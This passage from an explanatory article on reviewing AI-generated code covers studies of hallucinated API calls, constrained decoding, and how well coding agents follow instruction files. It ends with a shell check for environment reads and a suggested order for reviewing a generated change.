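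For AI-written code, a start-up check has the further advantage of exposing undeclared variables. A program that reads `MAPS_KEY` when it starts will fail during installation if the variable isn't set, while the person installing it is still there to fix it. But a start-up check would not catch a ten-second limit, because that is a valid value.

### What to give the model

Documentation can prevent some inventions, as it did for GPT-4o's Terraform files, but it works less well for functions that exist only inside one project. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on Java code from Huawei. The models got 12.75% of calls to outside libraries wrong, compared with 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. Listing the valid functions in the prompt lowered the error rate for the project's own functions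 only to 44%.

Chen and colleagues then tried a stronger method on 98 public Java projects. A program first analysed each project and gave the model an outline of the related files, the functions already in use and the valid calls at that point. Then, while the model was writing a function's name, the program blocked every token that could not lead to a valid name. On tasks where the call came early in a function, the average error rate of six models was about 70% without help, 29% with the project information and 17% with both. The project information accounted for most of the reduction, and the whole method added only about 0.02 seconds per call.

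Blocking tokens requires control over how the model runs and a complete list of valid names. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues blocked every token their grammar did not allow, Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate on Odex fell from 6.0% to 4.4%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%. The researchers attribute such losses partly to gaps in the libraries' documentation. A coding agent can get much of the same information by searching the project and running a type checker after each edit.

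Teams can also write their conventions in the instruction file that an agent reads at the start of a session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether agents follow such a file by requiring every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, which no agent would add by chance. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons. None of the 1,669 functions written without the rule had the comment. Neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference.

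The type of task mattered more. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent wrote a single button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing page layout. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, and in sessions with an omission, the first typically came around the fourth function. Mohammadi and colleagues found perfect compliance with 16 rules over a long session, so the result depends on the rule and the task. An agent may be more likely to omit a comment required in every function than to break a rule about a decision it makes once, such as where to read a setting.

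A written convention is worth having, provided that someone keeps it up to date, since agents also follow outdated files. But if a program can check the rule, the team need not rely on the agent's memory. This command lists every line of Python outside `settings.py` that reads the environment directly:

```
grep -rnwE "environ|getenv" --include="*.py" \
  --exclude="settings.py" .
```

A project can run it after every commit and reject any change that makes it print output. It would have found the worker's `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` in well under a second.

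### A review order for a generated change

It makes sense to run the checks that take the least effort first, so that a reviewer doesn't spend time on code a tool would have rejected. No study has tested the order below, and the effort figures are rough estimates except where the table names a source.

| Step | What it can catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the type checker, with type information for the libraries, and the security scanner | Invented functions and arguments, known dangerous patterns | On average 1 second for Mypy and 2.5 for Pyright (Miranda-Pena and colleagues) |
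| 2. Look up new packages in the registry and new flags in the help text | Invented packages and flags | About 3 milliseconds per command (Althoubi), plus a minute or so for each warning |
| 3. Search for settings read outside the settings file, and compare their names with the manual | Mixed sources, undeclared variables, documented options that no code reads | Seconds for the search, a few minutes of reading |
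| 4. Install and start the project in an empty container, with only the declared packages and variables | Missing packages, variables without a value | Minutes of computer time |
| 5. Run the whole program with one setting changed from its default | Parts that disagree about a source, default or unit | 12 seconds for the time limit, after perhaps an hour to write the test |
| 6. Read the change | Misunderstood requests, poor design | Minutes to hours of a programmer's time |

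Step 2 has to come before step 4, because installing a package can run its code, and an attacker may have registered a name that models often invent. The reviewer should therefore check both whether an unfamiliar package exists and who publishes it. Steps 3 and 5 matter most when a change adds or reads a setting. For other changes, the existing tests can usually replace step 5.
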